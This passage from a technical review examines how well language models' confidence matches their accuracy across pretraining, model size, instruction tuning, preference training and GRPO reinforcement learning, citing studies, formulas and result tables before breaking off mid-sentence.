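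Nearly all the base models, including those with under 1 billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered without chain of thought. It made little difference whether the prompt called for a single word or a full sentence. This is good evidence for the theory, because phrasing varies much more in full sentences, yet the models' confidence in the meaning stayed calibrated. However, the result only covers confidence measured by how often a model gives its most common answer across many samples. Someone who takes a single reply may not get that answer, and would have to sample many more replies to learn the model's confidence.

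The researchers also tested the condition directly. They added a small adapter, a set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed, to each of five Qwen2.5 base models ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They trained each adapter on the base model's own answers, right or wrong, to read a GSM8K problem and immediately produce the distribution of final answers that the base model would give. If the adapter could do this well, the model presumably already contained most of the necessary information.

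Three styles of reply gave 15 combinations of model and style. The base model's calibration error was low where the adapter came close to the true distribution. The gap was large in the chain-of-thought combinations and in the 0.5-billion model's full-sentence answers. Because most of the bad cases used chain of thought, some other effect of long reasoning is hard to rule out as the cause. But the 0.5-billion model's full-sentence result suggests that a very small model can fail the condition even without chain of thought, which would give size an indirect role in calibration.

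### The disagreement about size

Older studies found a more direct role for model size. Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, each trained on 850 billion tokens. On the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, larger models gave better-calibrated probabilities for the lettered options in almost all cases. The largest model was also well calibrated on harder sets such as LogiQA, and even on TruthfulQA when it could see the options.

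Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found a similar trend in Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters that all saw the same text in the same order. How much size mattered depended on the task:

- In predicting the next token of ordinary text, every model had an ECE below 0.1, and the smallest and largest differed little.
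- In predicting the first token of a named entity in Wikipedia text, which tests factual memory, both accuracy and calibration improved more clearly with size.
- On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, ECE fell steadily with size although every model scored only slightly above chance.

Llama 2, FLAN-T5 and OPT also improved steadily with size, but the first Llama family had outliers.

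Nakkiran and colleagues plotted calibration error against accuracy, which they used as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't publish training details. They found no correlation among base models without chain of thought. They noted that the earlier results concerned multiple choice.

In Zhu and colleagues' MMLU result, the larger Pythia models had a lower ECE because their confidence was lower and closer to their accuracy. Larger models can also have a lower ECE just because they make fewer mistakes, but that cannot explain this result, because accuracy hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be more aware of their limits. Another possibility is that the small models preferred certain answer letters regardless of the question, and that this bias faded with size.

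Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration error across BIG-bench tasks, even after adjusting for the score expected from guessing.

Kadavath and colleagues' models were better calibrated with five worked examples in the prompt than with none. Nakkiran and colleagues always used five examples, but Zhu and colleagues also put five before each MMLU question and still found a strong effect of size, so the examples don't explain the disagreement about size.

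The difference between token probability and sampled confidence can't be the whole explanation either, because the two measure the same thing when the answer is a single letter. If a model gives "B" a probability of 0.7, about 35 of 50 samples will be "B". Nakkiran and colleagues treat multiple choice as a special case of their theory.

The answer format seems the most likely remaining explanation. To answer a lettered question, a model has to match each letter to the text of an option, and it can get this wrong even when it knows the fact. Kadavath and colleagues showed that this skill is fragile. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 worked examples did not help. If small models are worse at matching letters to options, their letter probabilities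 will be miscalibrated for reasons that don't arise when they answer in their own words. Comparing both formats on the same models would test this directly, but none of the three studies did so.

The age of the models may also contribute. Kadavath and colleagues' smallest model had 800 million parameters and was trained in 2022 or earlier, while some of Nakkiran and colleagues' small models are much more recent and probably had far more training data for their size. If all the newer models already have low error, greater size can't reduce it much.

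### Judging an answer after writing it

Size helped more clearly when Kadavath and colleagues asked models to judge their own answers. The resulting confidence, P(True), was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5 when the prompt had no examples. With examples it was reasonably calibrated, and larger models were better at telling their right answers from wrong ones. Showing a model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on short answers.

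Comparing models of different sizes is tricky because each model judges different answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that smaller models' answers were easier to classify as right or wrong, whatever the size of the model judging them. On a set of programming problems, the Brier score did not improve with size, because the smallest models' programs were almost always wrong and a judge could score well by rejecting them all.

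They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the chance that they would answer it correctly. On held-out TriviaQA questions, the largest models were very well calibrated and the smallest less so. But this training transferred poorly to other tasks. The 52-billion-parameter model's AUROC was 0.864 on TriviaQA but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a story-completion test, where its predictions were uniformly too low. After training on four kinds of task, including LAMBADA, its LAMBADA AUROC was 0.853. Ordinary pretraining may produce calibrated answer probabilities by itself, but a separate prediction of success seems to need training on the relevant kind of question.

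### Calibration over long texts

The results so far concern short answers, but *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studies whole passages of up to 1,024 tokens. It compares a model's average log loss on human text with its entropy, which is its average log loss on text it generates itself. If the entropy is higher, the model is underconfident when generating and its text tends to become incoherent, while a lower entropy tends to make the text repetitive.

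In base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, entropy was far above log loss, and the gap grew as the text got longer. Size helped only a little. Cao and colleagues fitted a curve in which the error is proportional to the parameter count raised to some power. In newer families, that power was about −0.13 for Wikipedia articles and stories and about −0.35 for code, so a model ten times larger would have about 26% less error on articles and stories and 55% less on code. In older families, the power for articles and stories was close to zero.

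The proposed explanation is that a model sometimes generates a token it saw only once in training, and then has to continue from an unfamiliar context. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of generating such a token falls with the number of training examples m as m^(1/α − 1). For ordinary text, α is close to 1 and the chance hardly falls, because more text always brings more rare tokens. For the code dataset, α was 1.5, so the predicted exponent is −0.33. The fit is encouraging, but it comes from only three datasets.

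These base models have a large calibration gap, but they don't contradict the loss-based theory, which predicts calibration only where the correction is easy to learn. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) describes a correction that closes the gap without raising the loss by changing the probabilities of whole texts with a single parameter. But Cao and colleagues point out that it is infeasible to compute because it requires a sum over all possible texts, so it is evidently very hard to learn.

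### How calibration changes during pretraining

Zhu and colleagues also tracked the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model from training step 256 to step 143,000. When the model predicted ordinary text, its ECE fell very early and stayed low while accuracy kept rising. A model can therefore be well calibrated long before it is good at its task. When the model predicted facts, its calibration was extremely poor for the first thousand steps and took longer to improve. On MMLU, ECE fell during most of training while accuracy barely moved, then rose at the last checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues mention overfitting as a possible cause, but a single rise in one model could easily be noise.

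Durai (2025), in *Phases of Uncertainty*, a paper from the UncertaiNLP workshop, argues that calibration gets worse in the middle of training. Durai trained GPT-2, a small model by current standards, for 3,000 steps on the WikiText-2 corpus of Wikipedia articles, and repeated this with five random seeds. As a measure of confidence he used the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and a uniform distribution, which is higher when the model concentrates its probability on few tokens. He divided training into three phases:

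| Phase | Steps | Confidence (KL) | ECE, WikiText-2 | ECE, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50–1,500 | 9.471 | 0.0049 | 0.033 |
| Middle | 1,550–2,900 | 9.523 | 0.0058 | 0.040 |
| Final | 2,950–3,000 | 9.529 | 0.0057 | 0.040 |

In all five runs, confidence rose in the middle phase while calibration worsened, both on WikiText-2 and on unfamiliar articles from AG News. Durai recommends against releasing checkpoints from this phase.

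The effect is consistent but very small. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by less than 0.1 percentage points on WikiText-2 and by 0.7 points on news articles. The final phase covers only the last 50 steps, so it is unclear from this study whether calibration would have recovered later. The rise in confidence also results partly from the method, which uses peaks in confidence to decide where the phases end.

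It is also doubtful whether the experiment resembles pretraining. The average entropy in the early phase was 1.354, roughly that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model with random initial weights would start by giving roughly equal probability to about 50,000 tokens. Durai's runs may therefore have started from the published GPT-2 weights, which would make them closer to fine-tuning on a small corpus.

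The two studies can both be right. Zhu and colleagues measured a model as it trained on a huge, varied collection of text, and their widely spaced checkpoints could easily miss a change of a tenth of a point. The loss-based theory also allows such a change. Log loss depends on both accuracy and calibration, so it can fall overall while calibration gets slightly worse. The theorem also applies only once no simple correction remains.

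*Evaluating Persistent Calibration* examined whether confidence follows a model's knowledge of particular facts as training goes on, using checkpoints of Olmo 3 and of Marin 8B, another open model. It collected the questions that one checkpoint got right and another got wrong. If confidence depended only on how hard a question looks, it would be the same at both checkpoints and could not indicate which one was right.

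For Marin 8B on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the total probability of the most likely answer had an AUROC of 0.886 over all questions, close to the 0.890 of an adapter trained on the checkpoints being tested. On questions where the checkpoints disagreed, the total probability scored 0.760 and the adapter 0.825. Even 0.760 may overstate how well the method works, because the checkpoints that answer correctly are usually the later ones. On a different question set, a rule that ignored the question and assigned higher confidence to later checkpoints scored 0.783 for this model. Good calibration over a whole test therefore doesn't require confidence to change promptly when the model learns or forgets a fact.

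### Why a calibrated model still states falsehoods

If a base model has no information about someone's birthday, the calibrated response is to give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. If the model then has to write a date, it picks one at random and is wrong 364 times out of 365. Its confidence was accurate, but a reader sees only the date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that they asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

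Their paper proves a lower bound on such errors by comparing writing with a simpler task, which is to decide whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements in this task come from the training distribution, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half are random errors. One can use any base model as a classifier by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then:

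error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − |V| / |E| − δ

When nothing distinguishes true statements from false ones, the classifier is wrong about half the time and the first term is close to 1. For birthdays, |V| / |E| is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. If the shares are 45% and 30%, δ is 0.15. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is also the rate at which the loss changes as the probabilities of all statements above the threshold are scaled up or down together. If δ isn't zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so pretraining should keep δ small. Nakkiran and colleagues make the same argument for sampled confidence, but a small δ is a much weaker requirement than a low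 ECE because it involves only one threshold.

A base model that never errs on facts it couldn't have learned must therefore have a large δ. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but if only 10% of the replies in its training data are "I don't know", its δ is 0.9. Pretraining would push it to give answers as often as the training text does.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the bound can be stated in terms of the training data. Let s be the share of the N training examples that are facts appearing exactly once. With 99% probability:

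error rate ≥ s − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many never appear, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Correction terms can lower this bound noticeably, to about 18% minus δ with 100 million examples and about 8% minus δ with 1 million.

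An earlier version of the bound, by Kalai and Vempala, appeared in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The paper also shows that the bound cannot be made much stronger in general, because a program that memorises its training facts and mixes in random unseen statements at the right rate is calibrated and has an error rate close to the bound. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, the earlier result assumes that true statements are rare among all well-formed ones and that the model cannot reliably tell which unseen statements are true. Birthdays fit these assumptions well, but many other facts follow patterns that a model can learn. For those facts, the bound may greatly understate the difficulty or be irrelevant.

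Miao and Kearns tested the relation in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). Error rates changed with the share of single-appearance facts and with miscalibration, but the size of the change varied considerably between models and datasets, so the bound is not a formula for predicting error rates. But when they deliberately miscalibrated models by concentrating probability on well-learned facts, the models generated fewer falsehoods, as the theory suggests.

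Even so, a finished system need not produce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and decline all others. It would avoid errors by not being designed to match the distribution of its training text.

A larger or better-designed model can remove some of a base model's errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun that settles the choice is too far back. When both continuations are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence does not have this limitation. But a larger model has no more information than a small one about a birthday that never appeared in the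 training text.

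## What do instruction tuning and preference training do to calibration?

Pretraining often leaves a model with well-calibrated answer probabilities, but the later stages that turn it into an assistant usually make it overconfident. Researchers disagree about which stage causes this, partly because they measured different kinds of confidence.

The best-known early evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plotted the model's calibration before and after post-training (all the training stages after pretraining). GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before post-training and clearly worse calibrated afterwards, even though post-training improved its results on measures of factuality. Because the report compares only the start and end of post-training, it can't show which stage worsened calibration.

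Kadavath and colleagues had reported something similar a year earlier. In what they call a quick experiment, they tested a model that RLHF had made helpful and harmless, and its token probabilities looked badly miscalibrated. But they could largely repair them on three different sets of questions by changing the temperature, a number T that controls how strongly a model concentrates its probability on the likeliest options:

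p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

They used T = 2.5 for all three sets. If a model gives one option a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, this temperature lowers the 0.97 to about 0.68. The options stay in the same order, so the model still chooses the same answers. The same temperature worked on all three sets, which suggests that RLHF had sharpened the probabilities by a similar amount in each, without destroying the information in them.

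Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might damage calibration in ways that temperature scaling can't fix. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), for example, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with DPO had an ECE of 0.195, and temperature scaling only reduced it to 0.113. Further fine-tuning designed to improve calibration reduced the ECE to 0.024.

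### Why preference training sharpens probabilities

Instruction tuning uses the same log loss as pretraining, and this loss favours calibrated probabilities. Preference training has a different objective. Suppose a model can give answer A or answer B. If 70% of the replies in its training text are A, log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. Suppose instead that people prefer A in 70% of comparisons, and each preferred answer receives a reward of 1. If the model gives A with probability x, its expected reward is 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x, which is highest at x = 1. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so the probability may stop short of 1, but nothing in this objective rewards the model for matching the 70% preference rate.

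DPO has no separate reward model, but it creates similar pressure. It treats the model itself as a reward model, in which the reward for reply y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model, and β sets how strongly training keeps π close to π_ref. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

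If A wins 70% of its comparisons with B, this loss is lowest when σ of the reward difference is 0.7, which requires a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With β = 0.1, the log odds of A over B must rise by about 8.5, which multiplies the odds by about 4,800. A model that started with A and B equally likely would then give A a probability of 0.9998. Real training may stop well before this minimum, but the example shows how a mild preference can become near certainty.

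This reasoning applies to token probability and sampled confidence. It doesn't imply that a model's stated confidence will also be higher.

### Which stage does the damage?

Zhu and colleagues tested instruction tuning and preference training separately on LLaMA-7B and attributed the worse calibration to instruction tuning. They measured token probabilities on the same three tasks as in their Pythia experiments: ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia, and MMLU.

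Zhu and colleagues compared two datasets for instruction tuning. Alpaca is a synthetic dataset whose creators used a GPT model to expand 175 human-written tasks into 52,000 examples. OpenAssistant contains conversations written by volunteers, and Zhu and colleagues used 11,000 of its English exchanges. They trained on equal amounts of each dataset for three epochs (full passes through the data), updating all the model's weights in some runs and using LoRA, a common kind of adapter, in others.

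Calibration generally got worse after instruction tuning, most of all with full fine-tuning on Alpaca. It worsened with almost every additional epoch, though with LoRA the change was often only about 0.001. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one epoch, but its calibration then deteriorated. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, so it can't explain most of these changes.

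Log loss improves calibration only on text like the training data, and only until the model starts to overfit, so instruction tuning with it can still damage calibration. A model that sees a small set of similar examples three times can become very sure of those replies at the expense of everything else. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca did more harm than OpenAssistant because its examples are less varied. They found that Alpaca's replies are closer to one another in meaning, but they describe the explanation as mostly intuition.

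They then applied RLHF to the model trained for three epochs on Alpaca. They trained the reward model on replies ranked by GPT-4 and then fine-tuned the language model with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, again using LoRA. Three epochs of RLHF did not significantly worsen calibration.

Nakkiran and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They compared the base model Mistral-7B with two versions of it, one after instruction tuning and one after both instruction tuning and DPO. They measured sampled confidence as they had in their tests of base models. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were much better calibrated.

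| | LLaMA-7B experiment | Mistral-7B comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Token probability | Sampled confidence |
| Preference training | PPO, with LoRA | DPO |
| Model before preference training | Already miscalibrated | Fairly well calibrated |
| Harm from instruction tuning | Depends on data, epochs and method | Small |
| Harm from preference training | None that was significant | Large |

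The two results on instruction tuning are easy to reconcile. The worst damage to LLaMA-7B's calibration came from repeated full fine-tuning on narrow synthetic data, and using varied data or LoRA avoided much of it. So a better training recipe could plausibly leave calibration almost intact, as seems to have happened with Mistral-7B.

The results on preference training are harder to reconcile. Zhu and colleagues' RLHF updated only a small set of added weights, which may have limited the harm, as it did in instruction tuning. Their starting model was also miscalibrated, so there was less calibration to damage. The measure may also matter, since two of their three tasks involve continuing an existing text, and training on preferred replies probably does little to change how a model does that. But the measure can't fully explain the conflict, because the two measures should agree on MMLU's single-letter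 answers. PPO and DPO may also differ in how much they sharpen probabilities. One could test this by applying each to the same instruction-tuned model, updating the same weights, and measuring both kinds of confidence.

For now, the Mistral-7B comparison is probably the better evidence of how preference training can affect a model that is still well calibrated. However, it covers only one lineage and one method, and the LLaMA-7B experiment is more informative about instruction data.

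### Six base models and their chat versions

The harm also appears in more recent models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and chat versions of six open models on MMLU, using the token probabilities of the answer letters. They tested each chat version twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once with its own chat template, the formatting that labels text as the user's or the assistant's.

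The last column below is the share of answers that were wrong when the template was used. It is also the ECE a model would have if it gave 100% confidence to every answer it chose.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, chat version | ECE, with template | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
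| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

On average, the chat versions were 3.7 percentage points more accurate than the base models with the same prompt, but their ECE was 13.1 points higher. Adding the template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.74 points. The paper reports these changes with percent signs, which makes the effect on calibration look smaller than it is. Average ECE more than tripled, from 0.062 for the base models to 0.193 for the chat versions, and reached 0.220 with the template.

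Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the main cause of the harm to calibration "instruction tuning", but they use the term for all of post-training, which usually includes preference training. Their experiment therefore can't show which stage causes the harm. It does show that most of the harm remains without the chat template, so the chat format is only a minor cause.

In every family, the larger chat model has a lower ECE than the smaller one, mostly because it is more accurate. The difference is therefore little evidence that larger models keep more of their calibration through post-training. With the template, ECE is a little over half the share of wrong answers for both Llama models, 80% to 90% of that share for the two Qwen models, and close to 100% for the two Gemma models. The Gemma models are almost certain of nearly every answer, and the larger one has a lower ECE because it is right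 more often. In these six models, confidence seems to depend much more on family than on size. That could be due to differences in post-training, although six models are too few to be sure.

Nakkiran and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using sampled confidence and many more models. Among overconfident combinations of model and reply style, they saw little relation between accuracy and calibration error, except that accuracy limits how large the error can be.

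Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues may not have calculated ECE the way they describe. They say it covers the probabilities of all four options. A model that was certain of every answer and right 58% of the time, like Gemma 3 4B, would have an ECE of only about 0.21 on that definition. The published 0.421 fits the usual definition, based on the chosen answer alone. If they used the usual definition, the comparison with the share of wrong answers is valid.

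### Are models more confident in their own answers?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether the same models assign higher confidence to an answer when it appears to be their own. They put each of the four options in the conversation in turn, either as the assistant's reply or in the user's message, and then asked how likely that answer was to be right. They measured confidence in three ways: P(True), a stated percentage, and a choice from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", which they converted to numbers.

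Confidence was higher on average for answers in the assistant's turn, whichever way they measured it:

| Kind of confidence | Increase in confidence | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.098 |
| Stated percentage | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Stated in words | 0.268 | 0.261 |

Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was about 135% to 243% when the options came from the user, and 198% to 315% when they came from the assistant. GPT-5.2, the one proprietary model in the study, was also more confident in answers from the assistant's turn, by 0.076 to 0.222. The effect also appeared on maths problems, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without options, but it was usually smaller.

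The researchers call this an ownership bias. They attribute it to the model treating an answer in its own turn as one it had good reason to give. Models' known tendency to agree with users would have produced the opposite result. Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that a language model ordinarily has no explicit way to tell its own text from anyone else's, so base models normally have less information about who wrote an answer than models that use a chat template, which labels each turn.

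One weakness of the test is that the prompts differ in more than the position of the answer. In the version for stated percentages, for example, the question refers to "your answer" when the answer is in the assistant's turn and "the answer" when it is in the user's, and some of the effect may come from this wording. The models also hadn't necessarily chosen these answers, since the researchers inserted all four options.

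Almost anything that lowers a model's confidence will also improve its ECE on the multiple-choice test, because three-quarters of the inserted answers are wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence. This is easy to do and reduces overconfidence, but the drop in ECE doesn't show that the model gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When they plotted confidence under the two framings against each other, they generally saw no clear separation between right and wrong answers.

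### How reward models favour high stated confidence

A model's stated confidence is part of its reply, so preference training can affect it directly if the reward model scores some confidence ratings higher than others. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models do this. They first asked four released models to answer questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Two of the models had only been instruction-tuned, and their ratings were fairly spread out. The other two were later versions of the same models, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO, and their ratings were mostly near the top of the scale.

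To find the cause, Leng and colleagues used RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They appended a random confidence rating to the replies, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), and checked which version got the higher reward. They tested ArmoRM, a reward model for PPO, and Tulu 2 DPO, whose probabilities define a reward as described above.

| Comparison | Preferred reply | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
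|---|---|---|---|
| Better or worse reply, no ratings | Better | 92% | 75% |
| Same better reply, high or low rating | High rating | 97% | 60% |
| Same worse reply, high or low rating | High rating | 87% | 59% |
| Worse reply rated high, better reply rated low | Worse | 59% | 36% |

ArmoRM nearly always preferred a high rating even on the worse reply, though that preference is reasonable only on a good one. In the last comparison, the ratings made it choose the worse reply most of the time. The bias was much weaker in Tulu 2 DPO, so it may explain overconfidence less well after DPO than after PPO.

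Leng and colleagues then tried two ways to remove the bias from PPO:

- PPO-M retrains the reward model. It learns to prefer the high rating on better replies and the low rating on worse ones.
- PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation. It removes the stated confidence s (rescaled to between 0 and 1), scores the rest of the reply as r̂, and compares this with a running average r̄ of recent scores. The final reward is r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5).

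Under PPO-C, a reply that scores 1 above average gains 0.8 if its stated confidence is 0.9 and loses 0.8 if it is 0.1. The signs are reversed for a reply that scores 1 below average. Neither method requires the right answers, but both assume that a reply people would prefer is more likely to be right, which isn't always true.

The researchers started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B and tested them on six question sets, with and without chain of thought. Averaged over all 24 combinations, their results are:

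| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 0.567 | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.560 |
| Standard PPO | 0.594 | 0.362 | 0.956 | 0.555 |
| Standard PPO, some prompts request confidence | 0.592 | 0.388 | 0.980 | 0.533 |
| PPO-M | 0.599 | 0.307 | 0.907 | 0.562 |
| PPO-C | 0.597 | 0.298 | 0.895 | 0.563 |

Standard PPO lowered ECE in 13 of the 24 combinations, although Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse. The sum of accuracy and ECE helps explain this. It equals mean confidence if a model is overconfident at every confidence level, and is otherwise an upper limit on it. Standard PPO raised this sum in all 24 combinations, which suggests that stated confidence did increase, but often by less than accuracy. In an extreme case, Llama 3 8B on grade-school maths with chain of thought, accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, so ECE fell from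 0.437 to 0.257 even though the sum rose from 0.985 to 0.996.

The models were already very overconfident before PPO, with an average sum of 0.945, so preference training can't have caused most of the overconfidence in their stated numbers.

The third row of the table is the most direct test of the proposed mechanism. A biased reward model can only reward high ratings if the replies contain ratings, and the prompts for standard PPO didn't ask for any. When a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for ratings, still with the ordinary reward model, the sum rose to 0.980 and AUROC fell to 0.533. For Llama 3 8B alone the sum was 0.992, so the model must have given nearly every answer the highest rating.

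PPO-M had a lower ECE than standard PPO in 23 of the 24 combinations, and PPO-C did in all 24. Both methods also kept nearly all of PPO's gains on two tests of general helpfulness. But average AUROC hardly changed, so the models' ratings became lower but not much better at identifying errors. PPO-C's formula may be part of the reason. Its reward changes linearly with s, so a model that expects to score above average does best by stating full confidence, even if it is only slightly more likely than not to do so. A proper scoring rule would reward it for stating the actual probability.

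Leng and colleagues also tested a DPO version of Mistral-7B, though not the one that Nakkiran and colleagues used. The ECE of its stated confidence was higher than the instruction-tuned model's in six combinations of question set and prompt and lower in the other six, and the averages were almost the same (0.362 compared with 0.369). DPO may therefore greatly worsen the calibration of sampled confidence while barely affecting that of stated confidence, which was already poor. Confirming this would require measuring both on the same model.

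They then trained the DPO model further, also teaching it to prefer high ratings on better replies and low ratings on worse ones. Its average ECE fell to 0.224, and its AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.633, a larger gain than either PPO method achieved. More than half of the ECE improvement came from additional training alone, since ordinary DPO on the same pairs of replies lowered ECE to 0.283. But ordinary DPO raised AUROC only to 0.575, so most of the AUROC gain seems to come from training on the ratings.

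## What do reinforcement learning and long reasoning do to calibration?

Reasoning models differ from ordinary chat models in two ways. Their developers reward them for final answers that a program can verify, and they write a long chain of thought before answering. Either difference can affect calibration on its own, so comparing a reasoning model with a chat model doesn't show which difference changed calibration.

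### Why a reward for right answers sharpens a model

Rewarding right answers sharpens a model in the same way as rewarding preferred ones. Suppose the model can't distinguish between the questions in a group, and answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the other 40%. A calibrated model would answer A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, so it would be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Always answering A would earn more reward, because it would be right 60% of the time.

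The most common answer is A in both cases, and it is right 60% of the time. But sampled confidence has risen from 0.6 to 1.0, so the model is now overconfident by 40 points. Its single replies have become more accurate, although it hasn't learned to tell the two kinds of question apart. Near-total certainty would be justified only if training had also taught it to do that. Even a perfect verifier creates this pressure toward overconfidence, so reward errors aren't the cause.

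The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model may not prevent this. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence between the new model and the starting model, the best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by e^((0.6 − 0.4)/β). With β = 0.1, the probability of A rises from 0.6 to about 0.92, and with β = 0.04 it rises to 0.996.

### How GRPO raises confidence

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, explain in more detail how this happens under GRPO. The algorithm samples a group of attempts at each question, eight in their experiments, and gives each attempt a reward r of 1 or 0. If r̄ is the share of right attempts in the group, an attempt's advantage is:

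A = (r − r̄) / √(r̄(1 − r̄))

Every token in the attempt then gets a push up or down in proportion to:

w = [not clipped] × A × ρ − β(1 − u)

Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt, and u is its probability under the reference model (an older copy of the model) divided by its current probability. The bracketed term is 1 unless clipping sets it to 0.

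Clipping limits how much one round of training can change a token's probability. Training stops raising the probability of tokens in a correct attempt once ρ exceeds 1 + ε, and stops lowering the probability of tokens in a wrong attempt once ρ falls below 1 − ε. Zhou and colleagues argue that clipping favours increases. But the two limits are symmetric, so clipping alone seems a weak explanation for rising confidence.

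The pull towards the reference model is more clearly lopsided. If a sampled token's probability has fallen to a tenth of its reference value, u is 10 and the second term contributes +9β, whereas a tenfold rise contributes only −0.9β. Zhou and colleagues describe the pull as mainly limiting how far probabilities fall.

Probably the most important factor is that all tokens in an attempt share the same advantage, so a right answer reinforces every step before it, including lucky guesses and arbitrary wording. Repeating this concentrates probability on whatever the model already tends to write.

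The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 (easiest) to level 5. Its accuracy on the test problems rose from 31% to 70%. The table shows the model's average confidence, calculated from the token probabilities over the whole solution.

| Difficulty | Before training | Step 60 | Step 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Level 3 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
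| Level 5 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The paper describes confidence as concentrating near 100%, which overstates these averages. The averages also aren't direct evidence of overconfidence, because the probability of a solution's wording isn't the probability that its answer is right. But before training, confidence was 9 points higher on the easiest problems than on the hardest. By step 240 that difference had vanished, while the difference in accuracy had grown, so by this measure the model's confidence no longer reflected how hard the problems were.

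GRPO also updates the model most strongly on questions of medium difficulty for that model. If four of eight attempts at a question are right, the advantages are +1 and −1, and their absolute values add up to 8. If seven are right, each right attempt gets only +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65, so the absolute values add up to 5.3. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the reward contributes nothing to the update. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, eight attempts have only about an 8% chance of including a right one. The effect can still spread to other questions because the model uses the same weights for all of them, and confidence in the table rose most on the hardest level.

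### Supervised training and reward compared

*Know When You're Wrong* compares supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same log loss as instruction tuning, with GRPO and DPO. Its researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with each method for 1,600 steps on the same data from seven tasks: four with fixed answer options, grade-school maths, and trivia with and without retrieved documents.

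For the tasks with fixed options, they divided the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all the valid labels. For the other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and divided the probability of "Yes" by the total for "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the confidence is 0.75. The averages over all seven tasks were:

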